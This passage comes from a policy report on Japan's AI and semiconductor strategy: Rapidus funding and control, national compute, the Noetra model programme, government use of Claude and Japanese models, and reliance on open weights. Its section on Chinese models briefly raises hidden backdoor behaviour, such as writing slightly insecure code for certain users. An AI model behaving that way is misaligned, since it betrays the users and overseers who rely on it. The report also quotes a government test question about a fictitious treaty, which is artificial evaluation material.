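Dislike of binding rules is a less convincing explanation, because neither appeal is legally binding and Japan has signed a treaty on AI. The September signatories did want mandatory testing, which Japanese law does not require, and a cabinet that signed could expect opponents to ask when it would change the law. But in February 2025 Japan signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, according to *Canada and Japan sign Council of Europe’s first ever global treaty* on alainberset.ch, the website of the Council's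 secretary general. The convention binds countries that ratify it, but leaves them considerable freedom over how to apply its principles to private companies. Japan may be comfortable with binding rules as long as it can carry them out in its own way. The convention doesn't show whether Japan follows Washington, because the United States had already signed it under President Biden.

Slow procedure might explain a delay of days or weeks. Several ministries have an interest in any Japanese text on AI, and the organisers of the September Call may have given Tokyo little notice. If Japan joined the Paris Call a day late, procedure could explain that too. Japan signed the Pax Silica Declaration on the day it appeared, but it had presumably seen a draft well beforehand. The longer an appeal stays open, the less plausible it is that slow procedure explains a missing signature.

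Of these explanations, Japan's preference for its own forum fits best, but there are too few cases to be confident. The explanations could also work together, since putting the Hiroshima process first is an easy choice for Tokyo when it also avoids a disagreement with Washington. The evidence supports a narrower rule, that Japan reliably signs agreements the United States leads and decides case by case when the United States stays out.

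### Signatures as evidence of terms

If the United States invited countries to found an AGI project, it could expect an early and friendly answer from Japan, as it received on the Genesis Mission and Pax Silica. Such an answer would not amount to agreement to American terms. Most of the texts Japan has signed with the United States are so loosely worded that a government could comply with them and still refuse to share secrets, pay for data centres or limit AI training at home.

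A published text also doesn't show how it was negotiated. Japanese diplomats may have asked for a firm right of access to American technology in the Pax Silica Declaration and settled for a promise to try, or they may never have asked for one. The wording would be the same in either case, but the two cases would suggest very different Japanese demands in an AGI negotiation.

An unsigned text is even harder to interpret. A government may not have signed an appeal because it objects, because it is waiting for its ministries, or because it heard about the appeal too late. In Paris, Prime Minister Takaichi described the danger in much the same terms as the signatories, so if Japan did not sign, that would not necessarily mean it disagreed with them about it.

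The investment package is more informative because Japan had to risk money and accept American control over which projects to fund. But tariffs forced Japan to agree, so the package is weak evidence of how much it would pay for independence when not under threat. Japan's spending on chips at home is better evidence.

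## Rapidus and the attempt to make advanced chips in Japan

Rapidus is a Japanese company that plans to make 2-nanometre logic chips in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido. Logic chips do a computer's calculations, and the best AI systems run on the most advanced ones. Eight large Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony, NTT and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in August 2022, but most of its money comes from the Japanese government, which funds it voluntarily. By June 2026 the government had committed ¥2.6 trillion (about $16 billion), according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026).

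### What "2-nanometre" means

"2-nanometre" is a label for a generation of chips, and nothing on the chip measures 2 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). A transistor is a tiny switch, and its gate turns the current on and off. In a 2021 industry roadmap, the gates of neighbouring transistors in this generation are about 45 nanometres apart, and the finest wires repeat every 20 nanometres. In the newest design, called gate-all-around, the gate surrounds the channel through which the current flows, so less current leaks and the chip does more work with the same electricity.

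The trade ministry, METI, needed a stricter definition of what it was paying for. Its notice selecting Rapidus requires the chip to contain a circuit of six gate-all-around transistors that covers no more than 0.0187 square micrometres. More than 50 million such circuits would fit on a square millimetre.

Rapidus has only three rivals at this level: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. One reason is that a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print such fine patterns. Another is the difficulty of achieving a high yield, the share of chips that work. If a chip goes through 1,000 manufacturing steps and each step ruins one chip in 1,000, only about 37 percent of the chips survive. If each step ruins one in 10,000, about 90 percent survive. TSMC has spent decades removing such small errors, whereas Japanese logic makers stopped advancing at around 40 nanometres. An analyst at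 Iwai Securities pointed out that even Samsung struggles, according to a Reuters report reprinted in 凤凰网's *日本斥资1000亿，豪赌2nm* (2026).

### Who pays

The table gives the state's support in billions of yen for each fiscal year, which in Japan runs from April to March. The research figures are the ceilings in METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Research money | State equity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
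| 2022 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 2023 | 260 | 0 | 260 |
| 2024 | 590 | 0 | 590 |
| 2025 | 802.5 | 100 | 902.5 |
| 2026 | 631.5 | 150 | 781.5 |
| Total | 2,354 | 250 | 2,604 |

METI's research funding pays for developing the technology and is not a loan. Its equity investment buys shares, which the state could sell at a profit if Rapidus did well. For fiscal 2027 the ministry has asked for another ¥150 billion for equity and is considering about ¥300 billion more for research, according to Jiji Press' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus* (2026).

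Loan guarantees were still only a plan in June 2026. According to a METI briefing from that month, the ministry hopes to use them to persuade banks to lend Rapidus more than ¥2 trillion, and it intends to settle the details of later support in fiscal 2027 and 2028.

Rapidus raised its estimate of the total investment it needs from about ¥5 trillion to ¥7 trillion in its November 2025 business plan, according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). A little over ¥4 trillion of this is for 2-nanometre chips and at least ¥3 trillion is for later generations, according to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*. The state has so far committed a little over a third of the ¥7 trillion.

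Private investors have been much more cautious. In February 2026, 32 companies invested ¥167.6 billion, more than the ¥130 billion METI had expected. But Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026) puts the company's total capital at ¥424.95 billion, which leaves only about ¥7 billion for everything its shareholders had invested before then. The state has committed about 15 yen for every yen from private shareholders, so taxpayers currently carry nearly all of the risk. METI is counting on companies to invest about ¥1 trillion in the end, though they might reasonably wait until the technology works before investing heavily.

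Rapidus's accounts are little help in judging whether the business could succeed. The company had sales of ¥147.4 billion and lost only ¥375 million in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus 2025 Financials Unveiled* (2026). It had no chips to sell in volume, so most of the sales were presumably state payments for research.

### A small vote and a long list of vetoes

The state has provided almost 60 percent of Rapidus's capital but deliberately held only 11.5 percent of the votes in February 2026. A rule allows its voting share to exceed that of the largest private shareholder by one percentage point, which makes the state the largest voter but leaves private companies in charge. METI's advisory council (2025) recommended this partly because political and diplomatic considerations might otherwise put off customers and investors.

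In an emergency, such as likely insolvency or false accounts, the state can take more votes if talks with the company fail. It aims to reach two-thirds, enough to pass any shareholder resolution.

The state also holds a "golden share", which lets it veto certain decisions however few votes it has. The veto covers mergers, share transfers, sales of important technology and contracts with outsiders that involve such technology. According to a METI briefing from April 2026, criteria published in February allow the state to use the veto when a decision would endanger economic security or the aims of its chip policy.

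The arrangement is an example of the control Japan seeks when it can write the terms. Japan gave up most of its votes on everyday matters and kept a veto over changes it could not easily reverse. Forethought's consortium would give Japan a small vote but no veto of its own. Japan might ask for something like a golden share in an AGI project, covering decisions such as who may receive the model weights. But it could dictate terms to Rapidus because it was paying for most of the company, whereas it would pay for only a small part of an American project.

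### Progress and customers

Rapidus has met several of its early targets. It started its pilot line in Chitose in April 2025 and made working gate-all-around transistors there that July. In December it released an early design kit, a set of files that show chip designers what a factory can make. Outside experts have seen data on the company's yield, but METI keeps the details secret to protect Rapidus from competitors.

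On 21 November 2026, Shilov (2026) reported in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* that the company could make working transistors but was struggling to combine them into working memory cells. SRAM is the fast memory inside a logic chip, and its standard cell has six transistors, like the circuit in METI's definition. If the report is right, Rapidus cannot yet reliably make what METI selected it to make.

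Nikkei Asia reported on 3 December that Rapidus would delay full production of its high-end AI chips until fiscal 2028 or later (cited in Faisal, 2026, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*). Its standard chips, aimed at cars and robots, are still due between October 2027 and March 2028. A company executive blamed the delay on growing demands from customers. Data centres' demand is greatest for the high-end chips, so the delay affects the part of the plan that matters most for AI.

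Rapidus also needs buyers. By April 2026 it was talking to more than 60 companies and discussing rough price estimates with about ten of them, according to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026). In July it still had no customer committed to buying in volume, according to James's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026). The most likely early customers receive state support. METI is giving Fujitsu and IBM Japan up to ¥76 billion to develop energy-saving AI chips and expects Rapidus to make the chips, according to GMT8 Press' *The Japanese government will provide additional support of over 600 billion yen* (2026). The Japanese AI company Preferred Networks and the cloud company Sakura Internet have signed a basic agreement with Rapidus, and the chip designer Tenstorrent is also working with it.

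An executive at a potential Rapidus customer told Reuters that the company, which already uses TSMC, is hesitant to move its orders because it fears it could not go back if Rapidus failed. Rapidus plans to charge about $20,000 per wafer, less than TSMC (Shilov, 2026, *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC*). The lower price may not overcome this fear, because a company that sells AI chips would lose far more from a year without supply than it could save on wafers.

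### What would stop if Washington objected

If a Japanese company wanted Rapidus to make an AI chip for its robots, the company's engineers would probably design the chip with software from Synopsys or Cadence, both American. Rapidus would then make it with a process it developed with IBM. Rapidus engineers worked on the process at IBM's laboratory in Albany, New York, before moving it to Chitose, and Rapidus depends on licences for some of the technology. It would print the patterns with ASML's machines, using methods it is developing with imec, a Belgian research centre. American companies also make many of the machines that add, etch and inspect the layers of a chip.

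Washington can influence most of this chain, including parts outside the United States. American export rules can cover goods that foreign companies make with American software or equipment. In 2020 the US government used such a rule to stop TSMC, a Taiwanese company with factories in Taiwan, from making chips for Huawei. In May 2025 it stopped the main suppliers of chip design software from selling to China, and it lifted the ban in July. Both measures were aimed at China, and Washington has no obvious reason to treat Rapidus the same way, but it has the legal tools to do so.

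If Washington did object, Rapidus might lose its customers first. Most of the companies it is talking to are foreign, and few would place orders with a factory under American sanctions. New designs would slow or stop as software licences ran out. The machines in Chitose could run for a while without spare parts and engineers from their makers, but not indefinitely. Rapidus would keep what its staff had learned in Albany, though it might lose the legal right to use some of it. It would also have to develop later generations without IBM.

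METI's advisory council did consider some of these risks. It confirmed that Rapidus's technology licences would continue, and it judged that, "on certain assumptions" it did not publish, the company could respond to changes in foreign governments' policies. It also told the state to keep watching for such changes. The golden share would not help much here, because Tokyo can use it to stop Rapidus from giving technology away but not to make IBM or Synopsys keep supplying the company.

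Japan could also suffer from American measures against someone else. In September 2025 the US government extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The next day the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Asahi Kasei's research centre (2026) recounts that Japanese carmakers then feared they would have to cut production. Nexperia's chips are simple and cheap, but carmakers could not replace them quickly because every substitute needs long safety tests.

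### Insurance against losing Taiwan

The best argument for Rapidus is that Japan might lose access to chips from Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced ones. A Chinese blockade or invasion could stop the supply, but a factory in Hokkaido might keep running. Japan would need the factory most in such a crisis. Rapidus depends on American technology, but that would matter least then, because the United States and Japan would probably be on the same side.

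One factory could not replace Taiwan, but it might make enough chips for the most urgent uses, such as defence systems and power grids, if Rapidus had learned to make them by then. A harder objection is that Japan could buy chips from TSMC's factories in Arizona without spending trillions of yen. TSMC is also expanding there, and bought about 900 more acres in January 2026. But in a shortage the US government could tell those factories to serve American customers first, and Tokyo could not overrule it.

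Supporters also expect a shortage of 2-nanometre chips. Rapidus estimates that world supply will fall 10 to 30 percent short of demand in 2030, and METI reports that other analyses agree. Demand has since grown faster than most people expected. In May 2026 an industry body forecast that world chip sales would rise by about 90 percent that year, to $1.5 trillion. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at Omdia, told Reuters that many smaller customers cannot get capacity from TSMC. Rapidus hopes to attract them by processing wafers one at a time, which should speed up small orders and design changes.

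However, Rapidus's competitors can respond to the same forecasts by expanding production. TSMC began mass production of 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025 and reportedly plans three more factories for them in Taiwan. Samsung may raise the planned output of its Texas factory from 20,000 wafers a month to 50,000 if it finds customers. TSMC also expects to start making an improved 2-nanometre chip in 2028, about when Rapidus might begin making its high-end version. Rapidus could therefore enter the market late and find a smaller shortage than it had planned for.

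Japan's policy of strategic indispensability gives the project another purpose, since a country that makes advanced chips is harder to ignore. But this works only if other countries rely on Rapidus, and nobody will rely on it until it can deliver. Until then, Japan's indispensability comes from its existing suppliers of materials and machines. Minamikawa thinks these suppliers could benefit from having a leading chipmaker in Japan, which would be a gain even if Rapidus itself made little money.

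### The record of earlier chip policy

Japan had about half of the world's chip market in the 1980s and has less than a tenth now. State support did not prevent the decline. Elpida, which combined the memory businesses of NEC, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric, received public money in 2009 but went bankrupt in 2012, and the American company Micron bought it. The chip industry's association, JEITA, admits in *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略 2026年版* (2026) that people used to mock Japanese chip policy as too slow, too small and a "pie in the sky".

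The association argues that the government has learned from this and now acts faster, spends enough and works with foreign partners. METI blames the decline partly on trade friction with the United States and partly on Japan's insistence on doing everything at home, so it brought in IBM and imec. Their involvement probably makes Rapidus more likely to succeed than a purely Japanese venture, but it is also why Washington could do the company so much damage.

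The supervision is stricter too. METI's advisers told the state to report on the company's progress at least every three months and to check it before each new investment, and the Diet must approve the money every year. Even so, officials might not stop the payments. The trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, has called Rapidus a national project that "must succeed", according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds*. One official told Reuters that it would take ten years to know the result and that nobody could take responsibility for it.

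Japan has also tried a safer approach. TSMC is the majority owner of a joint venture with Sony, Denso and Toyota in Kumamoto, in southern Japan. Its first factory went into production in December 2024, three years after the venture began, and can process 55,000 wafers a month. It makes older kinds of chip for image sensors and cars, and a second factory will make more advanced ones. TSMC brought a proven process, so Japan took on much less technical risk, but a foreign company makes the main decisions about the factories. By supporting both this venture and Rapidus, Japan gets some production soon from a partner it does not control and keeps a chance of its own advanced production later.

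### Intentions behind the spending

The government's ambitions for chips go far beyond Rapidus. In June 2026 it estimated that public and private investment in semiconductors would reach ¥78.5 trillion by fiscal 2040, as part of the ¥370 trillion in its growth strategy, according to News On Japan's *Takaichi Government Targets 370 Trillion Yen Investment Push*. The government wants sales of chips made in Japan to rise from about ¥5 trillion a year to ¥40 trillion by 2040. The ¥78.5 trillion is a forecast that includes what companies might spend, so the ¥2.6 trillion for Rapidus is much better evidence of what the state will pay for.

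That sum is large even compared with Japan's promises to Washington. If Akazawa's estimate for the $550 billion package was right, Japan will invest only about ¥0.9 trillion to ¥1.7 trillion of it as equity. Japan has committed more than that to Rapidus in research money, which it will not get back. Three prime ministers have supported the company, so its funding does not depend on one leader.

The spending is poor evidence that Japan wants to be independent of the United States. The main research project's official title describes it as "Based on Japan–U.S. Collaboration" (Rapidus, 2026). Daishiro Yamagiwa, who leads the LDP's group of lawmakers on chip strategy, told Reuters that Rapidus might list its shares and manufacture in the United States. If the Japanese government mainly feared Washington, it would have put more of the money into replacing American design software and machines.

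Some of the motives for supporting Rapidus have little to do with security. By February 2026, 51 chip-related companies had decided to open offices or other sites around Chitose, and more than 2,200 people a day were working on the construction. A politician from Hokkaido could support Rapidus without having any view on Taiwan. Past spending is also a reason to keep spending, because a minister who closed the factory would have to explain where the money had gone.

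In an AGI negotiation, Japan would be unlikely to accept a rule that stopped it from making advanced chips. It would probably welcome American involvement in Rapidus, and a promise of large orders would be especially attractive because the company lacks committed customers. The United States could offer these orders at little extra cost if the project needed chips anyway. But Rapidus would then depend on the American project for income as well as on American companies for technology, and Japan would find it harder to leave the project.

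## Japanese computing capacity and AI models

Japan's AI runs mostly on Nvidia chips for now, because the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus does not expect to make its high-end AI chips in volume before fiscal 2028. Japan owns thousands of Nvidia chips, and several Japanese companies train models on them. If the United States cut off access to its frontier models, Japan would fall back on the chips it owns and the models its companies have trained, or on models that foreign companies have already published.

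### Who owns the computers

Japan's main public supercomputer for AI is ABCI 3.0, which belongs to AIST, a state research institute. Companies and universities use it to train models. METI also helps cloud companies such as SoftBank, Sakura Internet, KDDI and GMO buy GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations. Japan's self-sufficiency in rented GPUs was about 30 percent when this programme was starting, according to Asia Times.

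| Machine | Owner | Size | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0 | AIST | About 6.2 exaflops | Since January 2025 |
| SoftBank's main platform | SoftBank | Over 10,000 GPUs, 13.7 exaflops | By July 2025 |
| SoftBank's newer platform | SoftBank | 1,224 GPUs, growing to over 4,000 | Since December 2025 |
| Noetra's data centre | Noetra | About 27,500 GPUs, 140 megawatts | Planned for June 2028 |
| FugakuNEXT | RIKEN | Budget of $740 million | Planned for about 2030 |

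An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The figures are only roughly comparable, because makers quote them at different levels of precision. The numbers for SoftBank's main platform come from SoftBank (2025), and those for the newer one come from SB Intuitions' *SoftBank Corp. Launches AI Computing Platform Powered by NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* (2025). SB Intuitions is the SoftBank subsidiary that trains the Japanese model Sarashina on these machines. SoftBank also plans to rent computing power to other Japanese companies and research institutes (SoftBank, 2025).

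All five machines use or will use Nvidia GPUs. FugakuNEXT will succeed Fugaku, the national supercomputer in Kobe, which runs entirely on Fujitsu-designed processors. Nvidia is working on the new machine with Fujitsu and RIKEN, a state research institute, so Japan's next flagship computer will depend more on an American supplier than Fugaku does.

American companies own much of the other computing capacity in Japan. In 2024, Amazon's cloud business said it would invest ¥2.26 trillion in the country by 2027, Microsoft promised $2.9 billion over two years, and Oracle promised more than $8 billion over ten. Only part of this money buys AI chips, and companies seldom publish how many chips they have in one country. But Amazon's planned investment alone is more than twice the maximum the Japanese government may spend on its national model.

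Japan's share of the world's AI computing power is small. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 percent of the capacity in their dataset and China about 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for Japan and all other countries combined. The dataset covers only some of the world's machines, so Japan's true share could be somewhat higher or lower.

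### From GENIAC to Noetra

The government began by supporting many small projects. Its GENIAC programme, which started in February 2024, helps Japanese developers pay for computing power and connects them with one another and with companies that have data. The first two rounds supported 30 projects, and codenote's *Local LLM Development by Japanese Companies*, a survey on a personal website, counts 24 in the third. They include a self-driving model from the start-up Turing and a document-reading model from Ricoh. A country can train many specialised models this way, but none of the projects had the money to compete with OpenAI.

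The government is putting much more money into a single developer, Noetra. SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda lead the company, and 44 companies and organisations have invested in it, including Toshiba, Hitachi, three large banks and the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa. In June 2026 Noetra and AIST won a state contract to build a Japanese foundation model, a general model that other developers can adapt. Noetra will build the model, while AIST studies new methods with researchers in Japan and abroad. METI will provide ¥387.3 billion at first, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* (2026), and the total could reach ¥1 trillion over five years.

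Noetra plans to build the model in three stages. The first, due in fiscal 2026, is a model that can reason, follow instructions and handle Japanese well, to serve as the core of AI agents. By fiscal 2028 the model should also work with images, video and sound. By fiscal 2030 it should understand space and the physical properties of objects, so that it can control machines in the real world.

Noetra will start on computers that other Japanese companies operate, because its own data centre is not due to open until June 2028. The state's deadline for the second stage is March 2029, only nine months later. The Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn may help build the infrastructure, according to *SoftBank leads Japan's sovereign AI push, with Foxconn eyeing the compute backbone* (Tu, 2026).

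Japan is focusing on robots because its factories produce data about physical work that American AI companies can't easily collect, and because it has too few workers. The government wants 10 million AI-equipped robots in more than a dozen sectors by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). Hironobu Tamba, who left his work on SoftBank's language models to run Noetra, has called the company a last chance for Japan to matter in AI (Stan, *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*, 2026). Tamba has an interest in making the stakes sound high, but Noetra's investor list suggests that much of Japanese industry takes the idea seriously.

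NEDO, the state agency that manages the contract, gave a franker reason for the project in its March 2026 basic plan, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*. NEDO writes that the market for a general-purpose model could depend heavily on foreign governments' use of trade controls outside their own borders. It doesn't name a government, but the United States is the obvious example because it has used such rules in the chip industry. NEDO's concern, like the LDP's idea of AI sovereignty, predates the American restrictions of June 2026.

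NEDO also worried about energy. Japan imports most of its fuel, and if Japanese companies adapt foreign models, foreign developers largely decide how much electricity Japanese AI uses. Its third worry was that companies may be reluctant to send factory data abroad. Either of these reasons could justify a good part of the spending even if there were no risk of an American cut-off.

However, the agency's plan warns that Japanese companies might hit a limit if they did all the research themselves, and it calls for strategic cooperation with foreign partners. An American AGI project that offered joint research could present itself as continuing this policy.

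Noetra will share the trained weights within Japan before the project ends, according to NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, a summary of the winning proposal. A Japanese robot maker could then keep running the model even if Noetra went bankrupt. But the weights would be hard to keep secret once dozens of companies had them. If Noetra trained the model with American secrets from an AGI project, Washington would almost certainly object to sharing the weights this widely.

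### A trillion yen beside an American budget

Noetra's five-year budget of ¥1 trillion is about $6.2 billion at the mid-2026 exchange rate, or an average of $1.24 billion a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent that annual amount about every five days in 2025, when its capital investments totalled about $91 billion, mostly in servers and data centres. It told investors to expect roughly twice as much in 2026.

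The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Alphabet's investment also supports web search, YouTube and cloud customers worldwide, while Noetra can put nearly everything into one family of models. Noetra's private investors have also added their own money. Even so, careful spending could not make up a difference of more than seventy to one.

The funding is also spread unevenly over the five years. The state is providing ¥387.3 billion, almost two-fifths of the total, in fiscal 2026, which leaves at most ¥612.7 billion for the other four years, or about ¥153 billion a year. Even that is uncertain, because outside experts will review the project annually and can recommend changing its goals or ending it. Chen likewise reports that the later funding depends on progress.

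Much of the money will probably go to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* calculates that the planned data centre needs 382 racks of Nvidia's equipment, at $5 million to $7 million each. The racks would cost between $1.9 billion and $2.7 billion, or roughly 30 to 44 percent of the state's maximum contribution. The building and electricity would be extra.

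SoftBank, which leads Japan's sovereign AI programme, is preparing far more computing capacity for customers in the United States than Noetra plans to build for Japan. SoftBank and its parent company set up a business called SB Neo to rent computing power to American companies, drawing on energy and AI infrastructure on a scale of 10 gigawatts (SoftBank). Noetra's planned 140 megawatts are 1.4 percent of that.

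### What a training limit would mean for Japan

Two of the designs for an AGI project would limit how much computation Japan could use to train a model. If Japan's ABCI 3.0 trained a model at 40 percent of its top speed, or about 2.5 × 10^18 operations a second, it would reach MAGIC's limit of 10^24 operations in less than five days. It would take almost 13 years to reach the limit of 10^27 in Forethought's draft treaty.

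Noetra's data centre could reach Forethought's limit much sooner. It would take about seven months if each of its 27,500 GPUs managed 2 × 10^15 useful operations a second, which is only an assumption. MAGIC would rule out the Noetra project from the start. Forethought's treaty would not affect it until at least 2028, and then only if a training run were unusually long.

A Japanese negotiator could thus accept the higher limit without giving up anything the government has paid for so far. Japan might find it harder to accept the treaty's check that a larger training run was not teaching a model to automate AI research. Noetra's first model is supposed to reason well and run AI agents, and both skills are useful for AI research as well as for factories. Japan would want the treaty to define the forbidden abilities narrowly, or to let Japan's own safety institute do the checking.

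### GENAI and the models behind it

The Digital Agency opened GENAI (also spelled Gennai), the government's AI system, to about 100,000 officials on 29 May 2026 and has been extending it to the rest of the 180,000 in the programme. In July the system offered Amazon's Nova Lite and several of Anthropic's Claude models, according to eWEEK's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026). It had also offered PLaMo Translate, a Japanese translation model, since December 2025.

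In a survey of 6,439 staff in August and September, 71.7 percent of those who used the system at least weekly were satisfied, and they saved an estimated 1.83 hours a week on average (日本時事新聞, *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計*, 2026). In October the agency began to let staff build AI agents in it (春夏冬, *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表*, 2026). Losing the underlying model would cause much more trouble for a ministry that had handed a whole procedure to agents than for an official who used a chatbot to draft letters and could still write them by hand.

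The Digital Agency wants to rely more on Japanese models. It chose seven in March 2026, according to an announcement by Customer Cloud (2026), whose model was among them. The others came from NTT Data, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, NEC, and KDDI with its subsidiary ELYZA. Developers had to provide their models free for the first year and show that they could run securely on the government's cloud.

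The agency also gave each applicant a live test of 50 unseen questions. Its own account, デジタル庁's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026), includes a sample question asking for the main points of the "Tokyo Digital Security Treaty" signed in 2018. There is no such treaty, and a good model should point this out. Other questions covered Japanese grammar, administrative law, and Japan's history and official positions.

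Three of the models then went into a larger trial: NTT Data's tsuzumi 2, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and Preferred Networks' PLaMo 2.0 Prime. They run on Sakura Internet's cloud, the only Japanese cloud service approved for government use. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes a blind test in which officials see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The agency planned the tests for September to November, a summary of results for the winter and the first paid contracts for fiscal 2027.

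The trial will at least show whether officials find the Japanese models good enough. But eWEEK points out that people can prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. The agency has not published the mix of tasks or how it will count errors. A preference test also does not measure whether a ministry could work for a month with only a Japanese model, which matters more for Japan's bargaining position than whether that model beats Claude.

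### How Japanese the models are

At least two of the seven models draw on the work of foreign companies. KDDI and ELYZA built theirs on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that the American company Meta released in July 2024. Fujitsu develops Takane with Cohere, a Canadian company, according to GameBusiness.jp's *生成AIへの質問も回答も国内で、Cohereが推論基盤「Model Vault」を日本で提供へ* (2026). Preferred Networks designed and trained PLaMo Translate entirely in Japan, and NEC builds its models from scratch.

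Other Japanese developers have started from Chinese models. ELYZA-Shortcut-1.0-Qwen-32B and Flux-Japanese-Qwen2.5-32B both include in their names Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Swallow LLM (2025), a Japanese research project that tests models in Japanese and English, lists both on its leaderboard. NEDO treats dependence on foreign models as a general problem, since Japanese companies that build specialised models mostly use them as a base and cannot be sure the supply will continue.

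A model built on a foreign base still has some value as insurance. Meta cannot withdraw the copy of Llama 3.1 that ELYZA has already adapted. If access were cut off, ELYZA would lose the next version, and the version it used for the government's candidate is now more than two years old.

A Japanese model can also depend on foreign software to reach its users. SoftBank offers Sarashina to companies and local governments from its own data centres, but it runs the service on Oracle Alloy, a package of American cloud software (SoftBank (2026)). Customers' data stays in Japan, and SoftBank owns the model. If Oracle had to stop supporting the software, SoftBank would still have to move the service to other software.

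### How good they are

Few recent test scores compare the main Japanese models with the best American ones, and older claims need care. In June 2024 ELYZA announced that a Japanese version of Llama 3 had beaten GPT-4 on two tests of Japanese. This was an achievement for a small company, but GPT-4 was already more than a year old. The tests were also a poor measure of ability in mathematics, programming or long tasks, where most of the progress since then has come.

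The Swallow leaderboard shows why a single score can mislead. In October 2025 its organisers added questions about knowledge specific to Japan, which favour models trained mainly on Japanese text. The same models may do badly in programming, because far more of the useful material is in English. Japanese models are therefore most likely to do well in translation, official correspondence and questions about Japanese life, and least likely to do well in work such as programming, which would matter most in an AGI project.

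Model size also gives a rough idea of the gap in ambition. The largest of the PLaMo 3 models that Swallow tested in November 2025 has 31 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. SB Intuitions had built a model with about 460 billion by early 2025, but planned a commercial version with 70 billion. Nvidia expects Noetra's data centre eventually to train models with more than a trillion. Smaller models are cheap to run and often good enough for office work, so building them may be sensible, but a company trying to overtake Anthropic would not build one with 31 billion parameters.

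The Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, which responded to the American restrictions of June 2026 with a release of its own, has found a way around the shortage of computing power. It is best known for combining other developers' models so that they do better together than separately. This saves a great deal of money but works only while there are good models to combine.

The government's behaviour may be the best evidence of how good Japanese models are. In July its officials were using Claude for everyday work while Japanese models were still waiting for a trial. The second Basic Plan also relies on frontier AI to find flaws in important computer systems. The Digital Agency has political reasons to prefer Japanese models, so it would presumably have used them more widely if they had been as good.

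### Borrowing open weights

Japan doesn't need its own model to survive a cut-off if it can download a good one. On 3 December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Raschka calculated the lag from scores on a set of general tests, so it could be longer for a particular task. American laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so the real lag is longer than three months.

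Three months is still a very short lag. A ministry that replaced Claude with Kimi would have an AI roughly as capable as the one it had been content with in the autumn, and neither the US government nor the Chinese developer could switch it off.

A specialised open-weight model can outperform a closed one. In *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), the company Noeri reports adapting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, to particular professional tasks. On a test of finance and law, the adapted model scored 66.0 percent, against 55.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, at a quarter of the cost per task. Claude Opus 5.5 is not Anthropic's strongest model. The advantage holds only for the tasks that Noeri adapted its model for, but Japan's plans for "vertical AI" consist largely of such tasks.

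The Chinese models are a problem partly for political reasons. Kimi's developers work under Chinese law, under which AI services are expected to respect official positions, and Beijing claims the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers. More training can change how a model answers questions about the islands, but nobody has a reliable way to check a model for hidden behaviour, such as writing slightly insecure code for certain users. That risk may be tolerable for a shipyard's paperwork, but the Ministry of Defence would be unlikely to accept it, especially in systems that connect to American ones.

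Amazon's model avoids most of these problems but sets Japan back another three months. Amazon could also keep its next model unpublished, or the US government could forbid its publication, so the American option is weakest when Japan would need it. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their best work, for instance if the Chinese government decided that publication was helping rivals.

An AGI project might make the lag more important. Being three months behind hardly matters when AI is drafting letters, but it could matter a great deal if AI were improving itself and the leader made a year's worth of progress in that time. The project would also keep its weights secret, and developers of open models would have fewer published methods to learn from.

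Open-weight models weaken the case for Noetra as insurance. In the earlier invented example, a cut-off left Japan with 10 units if it had no programme and 30 if it had one. Suppose that downloading a foreign model raised the 10 to 25. The programme would then add only 5 units in a cut-off, and Japan would still give up 4 to run it, so it would be worth keeping only if the risk of a cut-off were above 0.8, instead of 0.2. At a risk that high, Japan would do better to stay out of the American project, so joining while keeping the programme would never be its best option.

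Japan can use a downloaded model only if it has computers to run it. The data centre that trains Noetra's model could also run Kimi or Ergo for the ministries in an emergency. The hardware might therefore be better insurance than Noetra's model, though the government talks mostly about the model.

### If American access ended

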